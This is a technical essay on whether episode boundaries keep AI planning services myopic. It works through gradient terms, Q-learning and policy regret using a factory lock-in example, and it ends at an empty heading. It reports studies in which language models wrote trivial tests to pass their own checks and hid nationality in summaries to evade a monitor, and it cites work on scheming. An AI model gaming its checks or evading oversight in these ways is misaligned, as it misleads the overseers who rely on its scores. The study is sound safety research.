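# Whether episode boundaries keep an AI planning service myopic when its plans reshape later tasks

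## What a planning service is and what counts as an episode

An AI planning service answers a request with a plan and leaves people or other machines to carry it out. A hospital might ask for a staffing rota, a city for an order in which to repair its roads, or a manufacturer for a maintenance schedule. Somebody scores how the plan turned out, and the developer uses the score to adjust the model behind the service. A natural way to organise this training is to divide it into episodes, each consisting of one request, the resulting plan and its score. Training on one request at a time doesn't seem to encourage plans that aim at anything beyond that request.

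A plan's effects continue after the request is finished, though. For example, the order in which a city repairs its roads this year affects which roads need repair when it requests next year's plan. A planner could therefore earn better scores over time by choosing plans that make later planning easier. Whether episodes stop a planner from learning to do this depends on how the training process uses the scores, which varies between training processes.

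### Drexler's planning service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Drexler (2019) makes a detailed case for planning services as a safe use of very capable AI. He describes AI systems as products of research and development that each deliver a service by performing tasks, and he argues against picturing advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals. Planning is a hard test for this view because, as Drexler concedes, a system that models the outside world, formulates plans and talks to people fits the classic description of a dangerous AI. He expects great demand for such systems anyway.

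His reply starts from the nature of planning tasks, which apply limited materials, time and money to ends that are themselves limited "in space, time, and value". For a system with such a task, gathering resources or securing its own survival wastes effort and brings no net benefit. Developers who optimize the system for its task can therefore suppress off-task activity, including off-task modelling and planning. This argument is good as long as nothing outside the task affects the system's later scores. It is weaker where a side effect of one plan raises the score of a later plan, because the side effect is then no longer a waste.

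Drexler uses engineering design as his example. A conversational layer turns the client's words and sketches into a rough concept. A second layer turns that concept into formal specifications with objectives and constraints, and goes back and forth with the client to refine them. The core of the service then proposes candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against the objectives and constraints, and repeats. A shared library stores finished designs so that later work can build on them.

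What comes out is a set of options with projected costs, benefits and risks, and people choose among them. Since those costs and benefits may have no common scale, Drexler would judge the options by Pareto criteria, under which an option deserves its place if no alternative improves on it in one respect without being worse in another. He expects senior decision-makers to keep the choice in their own hands, on the ground that a system able to make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. (He would also have developers optimize advice for its results on the condition that the client accepts it, and he warns that competition between services may favour seductive advice all the same.)

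Drexler's services also learn from their own past plans, though nothing so far requires this. Clients build and use the designs, and the resulting experience can inform later designs. The service's components remain stable and focused on their tasks, subject to upgrades that draw on "aggregated application experience". His model is the self-driving car. Tesla was then adding about 100,000 suitably equipped cars a year, and each car contributed driving data to a central training effort instead of learning alone. N vehicles can collect a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one vehicle would need, and engineers can test the new software before they release it. Large AI services would learn in the same way from successes, failures, and users' criticism and advice. Drexler counts collecting data and upgrading systems as bounded tasks too, and he points out that no component has the job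 of improving itself or optimizing the state of the world.

A maintenance plan changes the factory that the next plan has to deal with, whereas a car's trip leaves the road much as it was. After the factory carries out a plan, the next request describes the altered factory. The service answers that request, and the outcome goes into the pool of experience that developers use to build the next version. Past plans thus affect both the problems in the pool and the scores attached to them. Each task is bounded, but the loop that connects them runs for as long as the service stays in use. Drexler himself warns that coupled AI services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and he calls for research into when this happens.

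### Scores, resets and incentives

The terms for describing such a loop come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying actions and receiving scores. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose an action based on what it observes. It usually assigns probabilities to the possible actions, such as a 70% chance of plan A and a 30% chance of plan B for a given request. The score is called a reward, and training tries to raise it. The state is the condition of the environment when the system acts, and the initial state is its condition when an episode begins. A reset returns the environment to an initial state before the next episode. A chess program gets a fresh board for every game, but a service that plans a city's roads has to start each new plan from the roads as earlier plans left them.

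The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later scores count. If a policy earns the scores r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the quantity to maximize is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. At γ = 1 all scores count equally, and at γ = 0 only the first counts, which makes the objective myopic. With one request per step, a myopic planner chooses plans only for their effect on the score of the current request. Setting γ to 0 determines what the developer asks the algorithm to optimize, but not how the finished policy behaves. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, report that myopia is not trivial to achieve, although it looks like a brute-force guarantee.

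Distributional shift is any change over time in the inputs a learner receives. Krueger et al. call the shift auto-induced when the learner's own outputs caused it. A crash predictor trained on summer data faces a shift when the roads turn snowy, but its predictions did not cause that shift. A news recommender can cause one. If its developer measures how accurately it predicts clicks, the recommender can become more accurate either by predicting better or by changing its readership. Inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and put off moderate ones, and accuracy rises if the remaining readers are more predictable.

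Such a shift need not be bad. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a collision alarm that prompts drivers to brake, which prevents the predicted collisions and so changes the alarm's own data in the way everybody wanted. Similarly, a properly repaired pump makes next month's maintenance request easier. Clients want a planning service's plans to affect later requests. The shift becomes a problem if training rewards a planner for bringing about whatever later requests are easiest to score well on, by means the client never asked for.

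Whether training does so is a question about incentives, and much of the later argument depends on the paper's distinction between incentives that are present, revealed and pursued. An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve performance. It is revealed to a learner if the learner, given enough capacity and training experience, would come to perform the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden otherwise. The learner pursues the incentive if it actually performs the behaviour. In the news example, an incentive to drive readers away is present whenever some readers are harder to predict than others. A myopic algorithm that doesn't register how its recommendations affect the later audience leaves the incentive hidden. A different algorithm on the same website, with the same measure of accuracy, may reveal it. Even then, the recommender may not pursue it, perhaps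 because working out which articles drive away which readers is too difficult.

Developers commonly hide incentives from the models they train. For example, any classifier would score higher on its test if it memorised the answers, and developers hide this incentive by keeping the test data out of training.

The distinction affects how to read the evidence. If a planner has never tried to shape its later requests, its training process may have hidden the incentive, or it may have been too weak or too briefly trained to find the opportunity. Its behaviour would look the same in both cases, but a more capable planner could start to pursue an incentive that was already revealed, whereas added capability does not reveal a hidden one. Krueger and colleagues therefore used extremely simple environments in their experiments, so that the opportunity would be easy to learn and failure to take it would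 be evidence about the algorithm. They add that the behaviour may still occur incidentally when the incentive is hidden.

### Two meanings of "episode"

Reinforcement learning standardly defines an episode as, roughly, the set of states between an initial state and a terminal one. Carlsmith (2023) remarks in *Scheming AIs* that this definition does not say how to identify the initial and terminal states. He is investigating whether an AI might feign good behaviour during training to gain power later, so he needs to know how far ahead training pushes a model to look. He finds that the word "episode" covers two different concepts.

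The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or one user's exchange with a chatbot, after which a developer gives a reward. A developer creates one just by deciding to call something an episode.

The incentivized episode is the span of time over which training actually pressures a model to optimize. Some consequences of a model's action influence later adjustments to its policy, so a model that neglects them scores worse and training moves it away from the neglect. Other consequences influence no adjustment, and training does not penalize a model for ignoring them. The incentivized episode ends where consequences stop influencing the adjustments. For a training run that lasts from 1 January to 1 July, it cannot exceed six months, because no adjustment could have responded to anything later, but it may be as short as ten minutes. One has to work out its length from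 the training process and cannot simply declare it.

Carlsmith admits that this concept is somewhat imprecise. He has in mind causal influence, in which a consequence occurs and an adjustment then responds to it. But a supervisor with good foresight could predict an action's distant results and reward the action at once. Carlsmith excludes such predictions from his definition, though he notes that they offer a way to train a long-range optimizer on short episodes. This matters for planning services because Drexler's generate-and-test loop scores candidate designs in simulation, before anyone has built them. If the simulation included next year's events and the developer trained on its scores, one short episode could reward preparation for next year's requests.

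The two kinds of episode often coincide, because the environment resets at the boundary or because actions on one side have no evident way to affect the other. When neither is true, treating them as the same leads to mistakes. In Carlsmith's example, an agent can each day either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent, and the developer calls each day an episode. Whether training over many days favours giving depends on the algorithm, so it cannot be inferred from the developer's label or from the fact that gifts raise later scores. Some algorithms do not push the agent to give, even though giving would earn more points over the whole run, and Carlsmith suspects that this may be the default; others do push it to give. He calls his own understanding of the mechanics hazy and recommends examining each training process closely and running experiments.

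Language models are a real example of how an episode can be badly chosen. They produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a developer might well call the prediction of one token an episode. But as Carlsmith understands it, the standard architecture lets training shape the computation at each token partly for its usefulness in predicting later tokens. Calling each prediction an episode would then suggest a horizon of one token when training applies a longer one. Carlsmith worries most about this kind of error, which gives unwarranted comfort about how far ahead training makes a model look.

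One training recipe does not have this problem, but it shows how much a natural-looking unit can differ from the one that is scored. *Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes Occamy-1.0, a language model for office work such as updating customer records or completing finance workflows. One task can take hundreds of calls to the model, and its history can outgrow the amount of text the model can read at once, which is 128,000 tokens in the last stage of training. When room runs short, the model summarizes what it has done, and work resumes from the summary and the last few steps. Each stretch between these summaries is a segment.

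The episode is the whole attempt rather than a single segment, even though each segment has a beginning and an end and the model sees different text after a rewrite. The environment does not reset at a rewrite, so files stay written and the effects of tools persist. The Accio Team gives one score at the end of the attempt, and every segment shares it. The discount factor is 1, and the algorithm carries credit for the final outcome back across the rewrites. Credit fades with distance from the end, but the fading is scaled to the length of the attempt. By the recipe's formula, the first token keeps about half the weight of the last, however long the attempt runs. A summary earns credit only through what later segments achieve with it, so training pushes the model in one segment to make things easier for the next.

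The Occamy team intends that pressure, and it defines an episode as one attempt at one task, which is also the unit it scores. The team also isolates each attempt's working state from that of the others, which is feasible in a sandbox of files but not in a factory.

### A factory and two kinds of plan

Suppose a service plans maintenance for a single factory, and each request is an episode. An open plan keeps the machines in order and leaves the factory able to make everything it makes now. A lock-in plan rebuilds the production lines around fewer products and fewer types of machine. The rebuilding disrupts work, which lowers the current request's score by half a point, but the factory then has less variety to maintain, which makes the next request easier and raises its score by one point. Every request also loses half a point regardless of the plans chosen.

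| | This plan is open | This plan is lock-in |
|---|---|---|
| Previous plan was open | −1/2 | −1 |
| Previous plan was lock-in | 1/2 | 0 |

The numbers come from a test by Krueger and colleagues, who present it as a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its past self. Their "cooperate" corresponds to the lock-in plan here and their "defect" to the open plan, so the designer wants to avoid cooperation. As in their test, the planner is not told which kind of plan came before, so its policy is a single number, the probability of choosing an open plan. For the first request, a coin toss decides which kind of plan counts as the previous one.

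On any single request, an open plan scores half a point more than a lock-in plan, whatever the previous plan was. Over many requests, however, a planner that always chooses lock-in plans averages 0, while one that always chooses open plans averages −1/2. If a share p of the plans are lock-in plans, the average is p/2 − 1/2, which rises with p. Starting after an open plan, a planner that always chooses lock-in plans scores −1 on the first request and 0 on each later one, while one that always chooses open plans scores −1/2 each time. Their totals are equal after two requests, and the lock-in planner leads from the third. Choosing one lock-in plan instead of an open plan changes the discounted total by −1/2 + γ, where γ is the discount factor. This is a gain only if γ is above 1/2, so a developer who sets γ to 0 makes open plans the better choice.

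Lock-in is unwanted because it limits what the factory can make. The owner asks for maintenance and ends up with a plant that cannot make a new product when the market changes. The score does not reflect this because it measures only how well the maintenance went.

Subtracting points for a smaller range of products would work in a case this simple. Krueger and colleagues doubt that it works in general, because nobody can assign the right reward in advance to every strategy and side effect in real settings. A planner might make its next request easier in ways that no one thought to list. They propose managing the learner's incentives instead, which can discourage a whole class of strategies without listing each one. Drexler's human chooser would also help if the options included an open plan and the other plan's projected drawbacks included the lost products. The example omits this safeguard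 and assumes that the factory carries out whatever plan the service returns.

There is therefore an incentive for lock-in, worth half a point per request in the long run. The developer has declared that an episode is one request and wants the incentive to stay hidden. If the incentivized episode is also one request, training favours open plans and the service settles at an average of −1/2. If the incentivized episode also includes the following request, training can favour lock-in, and the average rises toward 0. A developer who watched only the average would mistake this rise for progress.

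## Why gradient training on single episodes gives no credit for later requests

Gradient training improves a model through many small adjustments, each in a direction that would have raised a score. If each adjustment is based on the score of a single request, the factory's planner should learn to choose open plans, even though lock-in plans would earn it a higher average score. This is because the adjustments leave out a plan's effect on later requests. In a case as simple as the factory, one can calculate that effect exactly.

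### The two terms of the gradient

The parameters θ of a planner are the adjustable numbers inside the model. Let π(a | s; θ) be the probability that it chooses plan a in situation s, and let r(s, a) be the resulting score. Let d(s; θ) be the share of requests that arrive in situation s once the service has used the same policy for a long time. The long-run average score is then

J(θ) = Σₛ d(s; θ) Σₐ π(a | s; θ) r(s, a).

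The parameters enter this formula twice. They determine which plan the service chooses in a given situation. Since earlier plans helped to produce the situations, they also determine how often each situation arises. The gradient ∇J is the rate at which J changes as the parameters change, and by the product rule it is a sum of two terms:

∇J = Σₛ d(s; θ) Σₐ ∇π(a | s; θ) r(s, a) + Σₛ ∇d(s; θ) Σₐ π(a | s; θ) r(s, a).

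The left-hand term (the plan term) covers changes in the choice of plan while the mix of situations stays constant. The right-hand term (the situation term) covers changes in the mix while the choice of plan in each situation stays constant. *Score-Aware Policy-Gradient and Performance Guarantees using Local Lyapunov Stability* (Comte, Jonckheere and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent sum for queues and similar systems that run without restarts.

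The factory has only two situations, one after an open plan and one after a lock-in plan. Let p be the probability that the planner chooses a lock-in plan, and q the share of requests that follow one. The average score is q − p/2 − 1/2. If q stays constant, the average changes with p at a rate of −1/2, the plan term. In the long run, though, q equals p, so raising p also raises q, which adds +1, the situation term. The full gradient is the sum of the two terms, +1/2, which is the slope of the long-run average p/2 − 1/2. Training that follows only the plan term pushes p down to 0, although following the full gradient would push it up to 1.

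Per-request training follows only the plan term of the gradient. *Poly-EPO* (2026), a paper on training language models to explore as they reason, gives the usual objective for single-turn tasks, which is to maximize the expected reward of responses the model samples for prompts drawn from a training distribution D. D does not depend on θ in this objective, so the gradient has no situation term. Omitting that term is correct for a fixed collection of mathematics problems. At the factory, earlier plans generate the requests, but an algorithm built for a fixed collection will still treat the requests as fixed.

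*IID vs Myopia*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes two cases that are easy to confuse. If the episodes are independent draws from one distribution, a cross-episode strategy brings no benefit for any algorithm to learn, and the situation term is zero. At the factory, the term is +1, but the algorithm doesn't compute it. In the terms of Krueger and colleagues, the incentive is absent in the first case and hidden in the second, and only a hidden incentive can reappear when somebody changes the algorithm.

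### What happens in one update

REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, shows how training leaves out the point from a later request. With a discount factor of 0, it samples a plan, observes the current request's score, and adjusts the parameters by that score times the slope of the logarithm of the plan's probability. If the only parameter is p, the probability of a lock-in plan, this slope is 1/p for a lock-in plan and −1/(1 − p) for an open one.

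Suppose the previous plan was lock-in, so that another lock-in plan scores 0 and an open plan scores 1/2. Weighting each update by the probability of its plan gives an expected update of 0 − 1/2 = −1/2. If the previous plan was open, the scores are −1 and −1/2, and the expected update is again −1 + 1/2 = −1/2. An earlier lock-in plan adds one point to both scores, which cancels out of the expected update because any change that makes one plan more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount. The earlier plan gets no credit for the point, because it counts only toward the next plan's score.

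This holds on average, but single updates can go the other way. A planner that nearly always chooses open plans usually scores −1/2, and each of those negative scores makes open plans slightly less likely. The rare lock-in plan scores −1 and produces a much larger update back toward open plans. Over many requests, the updates toward open plans outweigh those away from them by two to one.

Longer episodes change the result. If an episode contains n requests and training credits each plan with all the scores that follow it in the episode, every plan except the last also gets credit for making the next request easier. The episode's gradient is −n/2 + (n − 1) = n/2 − 1, which is −1/2 for one request, 0 for two and +1/2 for three. A developer who merged three monthly requests into one quarterly episode would therefore reverse the direction of training in this factory without changing the scoring.

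An algorithm can also include the situation term, but only if someone builds it in. Morimura, Uchibe and colleagues (2010) report in *Derivatives of Logarithmic Stationary Distributions for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* that most conventional policy-gradient methods neglect the term or make no explicit use of it. Those methods rely on value functions, estimates of the scores still to come, and reduce the resulting bias by using a discount factor close to 1. In the factory, an estimate with discount factor γ comes to −1/2 + γ, which approaches the correct +1/2 as γ approaches 1. Morimura and colleagues instead estimate how the mix of situations changes with the policy, which lets an algorithm follow the gradient of the long-run average even at γ = 0. A discount factor of 0 therefore keeps a planner myopic only if the rest of the algorithm ignores the situation term.

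The term is hard to estimate, so it is unlikely to be included unnoticed. Comte and colleagues point out that it depends in a complicated way on how the environment responds to actions, which the learner usually doesn't know. They avoid this problem for certain queueing systems whose long-run behaviour has a known mathematical form, because a few summary quantities such as queue lengths contain the needed information. Their learner cannot restart the queue, so the last state of one stretch of training is the first state of the next. A factory's state carries over in the same way, and its owner would normally want a learner that takes this into account. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) reports that ordinary practice makes a related omission. It leaves out a discount weight that belongs to a standard form of the gradient, so the update no longer accounts properly for how the policy changes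 the mix of states.

### Policy regret

A planner that per-request training has brought to p = 0 averages −1/2 where it could have averaged 0. Online learning theory, which studies learners that choose and receive losses round after round, has a measure for this shortfall. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) starts from the usual measure, regret, which compares the learner's loss with that of the best fixed alternative. Regret substitutes the alternative one round at a time and leaves the earlier history unchanged. This comparison makes sense if earlier actions don't affect later losses. If they do, it describes an impossible situation in which the environment reacts to the learner's real choices while the learner secretly makes different ones.

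Arora and colleagues therefore define policy regret, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had by following the alternative from the beginning. The two measures rank the factory's planners in opposite orders. Take T requests, at least two, starting after an open plan:

| | Total score | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always open | −T/2 | 0 | T/2 − 1 |
| Always lock-in | −1 | T/2 | 0 |

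On any single request, a lock-in plan would have scored half a point less than the open plan, so the planner that always chooses open plans has no ordinary regret. Over 100 requests, however, its policy regret is 49 points. Per-request training removes ordinary regret but not policy regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) raises the question of whether a learner without policy regret must also be without ordinary regret. In the factory it need not be, since the lock-in planner has no policy regret but has half a point of ordinary regret per request. A developer who wants the factory to stay flexible should accept the policy regret.

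No algorithm can keep policy regret low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment in which one particular first action brings the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the learner does afterwards. Low policy regret is possible if the environment has bounded memory, meaning that losses depend only on the last few actions. The factory's memory extends back one plan. For bounded memory, Arora and colleagues propose holding an action for a block of rounds and giving the learner only the block's average loss. With blocks of a suitable length, policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T (as T^(2/3) for a choice among a fixed set of actions).

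Scoring requests in blocks is an improvement for most purposes, and an engineer might well do it just to get a less noisy score. In the factory, though, it has the same effect as a longer episode. Lock-in plans score higher than the alternatives once a block contains three or more requests, so training would then reward lock-in.

### Tests on small learners and on language models

Krueger and colleagues tested the prediction in 2020 on two toy problems. One is the factory example under its original labels, trained with REINFORCE at a discount factor of 0. In the other, a learner predicts two numbers at every step. Both vary at random around 0, so 0 is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first stops varying at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error at the current step and removes the first number's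 whole variance from the error at the next. Plain stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts a model a little after each example or small batch, pulls the second prediction back to 0.

Both baselines passed, and the learners almost never took the cross-episode incentive. Many failed once the experimenters added population-based training, a slower process that copies the better performers. The baseline result agrees with the arithmetic, but it is weak evidence about a capable planner because a policy made of one number cannot plan ahead. Such a policy could come to shape its later tasks only through unplanned changes during training, whereas a large model might work out how to do it.

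A later paper, *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), comes closer to that case. It trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, on two-step tasks. In one task, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code, which is scored partly on those tests. Correct but trivial tests make the second step easier, much as a lock-in plan makes the next request easier. *MONA* trained one version with ordinary reinforcement learning, which carries the second step's score back to the first, and another with the same scores but no credit across steps. Over ten runs of each, the ordinary version learned to write trivial tests, and its code did badly on separate high-quality tests. The version without credit across steps earned a lower measured score but wrote better code.

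Both versions tried the trivial tests during training, so the myopic version had found the opportunity and training did not reinforce it. A second task had the same outcome. The model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. In the constructed data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summary, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality missed it. Under myopic training, changing the nationality on an application did not affect the model's performance.

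The boundary in these experiments lies between two steps of one task, and none of the experiments carried changes to the world over from one user's request to the next. In the programming task, the experimenters also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer so that training had something to improve, and they believe this affected what it explored. Still, the experiments remove credit at a boundary as per-request training does, and they used a learner that could exploit the next step.

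*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) compares trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, with known decision rules. Transformers that learned from the final outcome behaved most like a rule that plans over the full horizon, while those that learned from a one-step reward behaved most like a rule that looks one step ahead. When the experimenters varied the discount factor, the closest rule changed somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7. The steps are again within an episode, but the results show that transformers learned to look further ahead when training gave credit for later steps.

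### Whether gradient descent removes farsightedness

The tests don't show what happens to a planner that is already farsighted, perhaps from earlier training. Commenters on the AI Alignment Forum argued about this in 2019 under a post on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. The post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019), listed the risk that training might not produce a model that cares only about the current episode. One commenter, Ofer, offered an algorithm to show that training in episodes doesn't ensure that it will. After each episode, the algorithm leaves the model alone if it succeeded and replaces all its parameters with random ones if it failed. If the algorithm runs for long enough, it should settle on a model that succeeds in every future episode.

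In the factory, this algorithm ends in lock-in. Suppose a score of 0 or more counts as success, and each random replacement is a planner that always chooses one kind of plan. A planner that always chooses open plans scores −1/2 by its second request, and the algorithm replaces it. A lock-in planner may fail on its first request, but if it succeeds, it scores 0 on every later one and is never replaced. The algorithm therefore favours planners that make their own later tasks easier, even though each update depends only on the current score.

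Wei Dai replied that online gradient descent, which updates the model after each episode as it arrives, should behave differently. The gradient for a single episode leads away from parameters that worsen the current result in order to improve later ones. Ofer agreed, and maintained his point only for evolutionary algorithms. Wei Dai then extended the argument to models that are already farsighted. Such a model probably has parameters that control how far ahead it looks, such as an internal discount rate. Turning them down would improve the current episode, so a farsighted model is not a stable resting point, and training would continue until the model was myopic. (Evan Hubinger objected that an agent might naturally carry its discounting past a messy episode boundary.)

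Suppose the planner in the factory example adds w times the next request's expected score to the current one and usually chooses the plan with the higher sum. It prefers lock-in plans if w is above 1/2. Raising w makes lock-in plans more likely, which lowers the current score, so the per-request gradient reduces w. The gradient is strongest near 1/2, where a small change in w alters many choices. Well below 1/2, the planner chooses open plans almost every time, and the gradient nearly vanishes before w reaches 0. Training therefore removes farsighted behaviour that lowers scores during training, but it can leave some farsightedness that has not yet lowered them.

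Paul Christiano, another participant, defined an episodic algorithm as one that optimizes performance within an episode while "treating episode initial conditions as fixed". By that definition, Ofer's algorithm is not episodic. Wei Dai asked how to recognise an episodic algorithm without simulating it. Christiano knew of no mechanical test, but suggested asking whether the algorithm would be more likely to produce a policy that raises future episodes' rewards. For Ofer's algorithm the answer is yes, because only such policies last. Christiano added that most common algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, to optimizing reward per episode. He gave no proofs in the thread, and he limited the claim to the outer optimizer, which is the training algorithm and excludes any optimization the trained model does itself.

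### What the argument establishes and what it assumes

The two-term gradient supports only the limited conclusion that training on single episodes creates no systematic pressure to optimize across episodes. Farquhar and colleagues use causal diagrams to prove a matching result. An agent that receives credit for one step has an incentive to control the current state and reward but not later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it an incentive to control them all.

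Plans may still change later tasks by accident. Krueger and colleagues vary the immediate effect of the lock-in choice, which in the factory is a loss of half a point. If rebuilding lost no points, the per-request gradient would be zero, and p would stay near its starting value or wander with the noise of training. If rebuilding immediately saved half a point of maintenance, a perfectly myopic planner would learn to choose it every time, and the factory would end up as inflexible as under a planner that intended this. Krueger and colleagues also note that hiding an incentive to change something is different from creating an incentive to preserve it, and nothing in per-request training rewards the planner for keeping the factory flexible.

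Even this limited conclusion holds only if the algorithm treats the initial situations as fixed, which the methods of Morimura and Comte do not, and if no credit crosses the episode boundary. Resetting the environment does not guarantee the second condition. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026), the environment resets after each episode, but the language model keeps the transcript of all its earlier episodes on the task. Training such a model on its total score over the series would reward it for using early episodes to prepare for later ones.

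The score for a step must not depend on what happens in later steps. Farquhar and colleagues scored the first step of the loan task by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and then grading the decision. The training was still myopic, but the model went back to conveying nationality in its summaries, because the first step's score now depended on what the summary led to. *Agentic In-Context Learning* reports a similar result. Its transformers still planned over the full horizon when trained with a step-by-step reward designed to preserve the objective of the final outcome. Simulated scores of the kind Drexler describes carry the same risk.

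Finally, the data must not associate a plan with benefits that came from an earlier one. REINFORCE meets this condition in the factory because its expected update is −1/2 whichever plan came before. A learner that keeps one average score for each kind of plan can violate it. If lock-in plans tend to follow other lock-in plans, their average includes the extra point that the previous plan produced, and they can look as good as open plans even to a learner with a discount factor of 0.

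## How state carried between requests can mislead a learner meant to be myopic

A learner that keeps one average score for each kind of plan can credit a lock-in plan with the point that the previous plan earned. This can happen without a second process that compares or selects planners, because the same planner usually serves consecutive requests. If it chooses a lock-in plan now, it probably chose one last time.

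### How strong the correlation has to be

Every request in the factory starts at −1/2. A lock-in plan now takes off another half point, and a lock-in plan last time adds a point. Over any collection of records, the averages are therefore

average for lock-in plans = P(lock-in before | lock-in now) − 1

average for open plans = P(lock-in before | open now) − 1/2.

Here P(lock-in before | lock-in now) is the share of lock-in plans that followed another lock-in plan, and P(lock-in before | open now) is the share of open plans that followed a lock-in plan. Lock-in plans have the higher average when

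P(lock-in before | lock-in now) − P(lock-in before | open now) > 1/2.

The difference on the left is 0 if consecutive plans are unrelated and 1 if the planner always repeats its previous plan. The 1/2 on the right is the half point a lock-in plan loses immediately, divided by the one point it earns later. If shaping the next request loses fewer points, a weaker correlation can mislead the learner. If rebuilding the production lines lost a tenth of a point instead of half a point, any difference above 0.1 would be enough.

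Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of records from two versions of the planner. One chose lock-in plans 95% of the time and the other 5%, and neither took account of the previous plan. Of the pooled lock-in plans, 95% come from the first version, where 95% of plans follow a lock-in plan, and 5% come from the second, where 5% do. The share of lock-in plans that followed another lock-in plan is therefore 0.905, while the share of open plans that followed a lock-in plan is 0.095. The difference is 0.81, well above the threshold.

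| Records | Average for lock-in plans | Average for open plans |
|---|---|---|
| Version that chose lock-in 95% of the time | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Version that chose lock-in 5% of the time | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Both versions pooled | about −0.10 | about −0.41 |

Open plans score half a point higher than lock-in plans within each version's records, but about 0.3 points lower when the records are pooled. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. It happens because most of the lock-in records come from the version that kept its factory easy to maintain, while most of the open records come from the version that didn't.

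This happens only if the two versions differ a lot. With equal amounts of data and lock-in rates equally far above and below 50%, the difference between the shares is the square of the gap between the rates. Rates of 80% and 20% give a difference of 0.36, which leaves open plans ahead, but at 90% and 10% the difference is 0.64, enough to put them behind.

Fresh samples from one fixed policy avoid the error if the policy does not depend on the previous plan. Each choice is then independent of the last, so lock-in plans precede both kinds of plan equally often. Both averages therefore include the same share of inherited points, and open plans lead by the full half point. REINFORCE benefits from this because it updates on the latest plan and then discards the record, whereas a running average keeps scores from when the planner behaved differently.

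### The Q-learning experiment

Krueger and colleagues tested such a learner on the original version of the factory problem. They used Q-learning, which estimates each action's value (its Q-value) and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. They set the discount factor to 0 and computed each Q-value as the plain average of all the scores that action had received. The exploration rate was 0.1, so the learner chose at random on a tenth of its turns. If those random choices were split evenly between the two actions, the learner took its preferred action 95% of the time and the other 5%, as in the worked case.

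In 10 of 30 runs, the learner mostly chose the equivalent of lock-in plans, and both Q-values stayed near −0.07. An average score of −0.07 corresponds to lock-in plans on 86% of requests, which agrees with the 80–90% that the experimenters observed in several failing runs. In the other runs, the learner settled on open plans, with Q-values of about −0.92 for lock-in and −0.45 for open, close to the table's averages for a planner that chooses lock-in 5% of the time.

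The near-tie in the failing runs arises because an open plan's score depends on the plan before it. While the learner prefers lock-in plans, its occasional open plans nearly always follow a lock-in plan and score 1/2, which raises the average for open plans. Once that average exceeds the one for lock-in plans, the learner switches to open plans. The first still scores 1/2, but the next ones follow open plans and score −1/2, which lowers the average until the learner goes back to lock-in. The average for lock-in plans hardly moves while the learner prefers open plans, because it rarely tries lock-in then.

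Most runs lasted 3,000 steps. Krueger and colleagues extended some to 50,000 and still saw the failure, though they note that they have not proved it lasts indefinitely. They suspect that the same correlation explains why population-based training can fail even when it compares learners after every step.

The learner failed only when the experimenters initialized it in a particular way; otherwise it always ended up with open plans. They gave it one invented memory, of an open plan that followed another open plan and scored −1/2, so open plans began with a poor record. They also had it start in the situation that follows a lock-in plan, where it would otherwise start half the time, so a lock-in plan on the first request would score 0 instead of −1.

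The experiment therefore shows that the error can sustain itself once something has started it. The figure of one run in three is weak evidence of how often a real service would fail, because the experimenters chose the start that made failure possible. Still, a real service rarely begins with an empty record and a coin toss. It may inherit both a log from an earlier version and a factory altered by that version's plans, and an unlucky combination of the two could have the same effect as the invented memory.

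If the learner had seen which plan came before and kept a separate average for each case, it would have found that open plans did better in both. A maintenance request normally describes the factory, so a planner with a good description is much less likely to be misled this way. It can still be misled by things that past plans have changed and the request leaves out, such as how well the staff have learned to work with a simplified plant.

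### The same error between competing learners

Economists have found a closely related error in algorithms that set prices. In *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, Banchio and Mantegazza (2022) analyse independent learners, including Q-learners with random exploration, that repeatedly play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Although nobody designed these learners to reward or punish an opponent, they can enter cycles in which they cooperate most of the time. Banchio and Mantegazza derive these cycles mathematically from a continuous-time approximation of the learning process, rather than relying on a few simulated runs.

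The cause is again an outdated estimate for an action the learner seldom takes. While both learners cooperate, each comes to estimate a high value for cooperating. Occasional competitive moves earn high rewards, so one learner switches to competing, and the other soon follows. Both then get low rewards, and their estimates for competing fall. Their estimates for cooperating stay near the old, high value because neither learner is cooperating, so both eventually return to it.

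In the factory, the planner's own previous plan takes the place of the opponent, so the economists' result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how often it would affect a single planner. Banchio and Mantegazza also identify what stops the cycles. They prove that algorithms which update the estimates for all actions at the same speed learn to avoid any action that does worse than another whatever the opponent does. The factory's equivalent would be to score both kinds of plan for the same plant at every request, including the one the planner did not choose. Both scores would contain the inherited point, and open plans would rate higher. This requires a reliable estimate of how the rejected plan would have done, which a developer may not have.

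### Where a planning service carries state

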